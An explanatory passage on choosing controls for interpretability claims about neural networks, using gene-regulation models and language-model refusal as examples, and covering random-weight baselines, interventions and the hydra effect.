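Planting a false signal can detect residual confounding. For example, a researcher could assign artificial "regulatory" labels based only on co-expression measured in half of the cells, then match on co-expression measured in the other half. The labels carry no information beyond co-expression, so if the test finds regulation more than 5% of the time, the matching is too coarse or the measurement too noisy.

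### Which control suits which claim

The right null also depends on what the researcher claims about the network.

| Claim | Suitable control | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Shuffled labels and new test items, with shortcuts such as word identity ruled out | Whether training produced it |
| Training put it there | The same analysis on the same architecture with random weights | Whether the network uses it |
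| The model uses it | Changing that part of the activations, compared with equally large random changes | Whether it is the only route to the behaviour |
| It reflects a mechanism in the world, such as gene regulation | Matching on confounders but not mediators, then an experiment on the cells themselves | Whether the result holds in other tissues or conditions |

A random-weight baseline is therefore the wrong test of whether information is present. If a probe can predict sentiment from an untrained BERT's representations, they contain information about sentiment, even though training didn't put it there.

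Joshi and colleagues separate several of these claims using the example of refusal, where a language model declines a request. If activations predict refusal, refusal is readable from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they influence refusal on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that researchers have found the model's only refusal mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This figure depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong.

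Work on models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words has the same gap. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) points out that claims about this reasoning often rest on patterns researchers can read from the vectors, without evidence that those patterns affect the models' answers.

Deletion tests can miss real effects when other components take over, as in the four-unit network with two circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this as the "hydra effect". Replacing part of an activation can also produce false positives by switching on a pathway the model wouldn't normally use for the task.

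Even a successful intervention on the network provides no evidence about the cells. If changing a direction in Geneformer's activations changes its predictions, the model uses that direction, but the direction may represent only co-expression. To show that it represents regulation, a researcher still has to compare its predictions for suppressed genes with those of the simple baselines.
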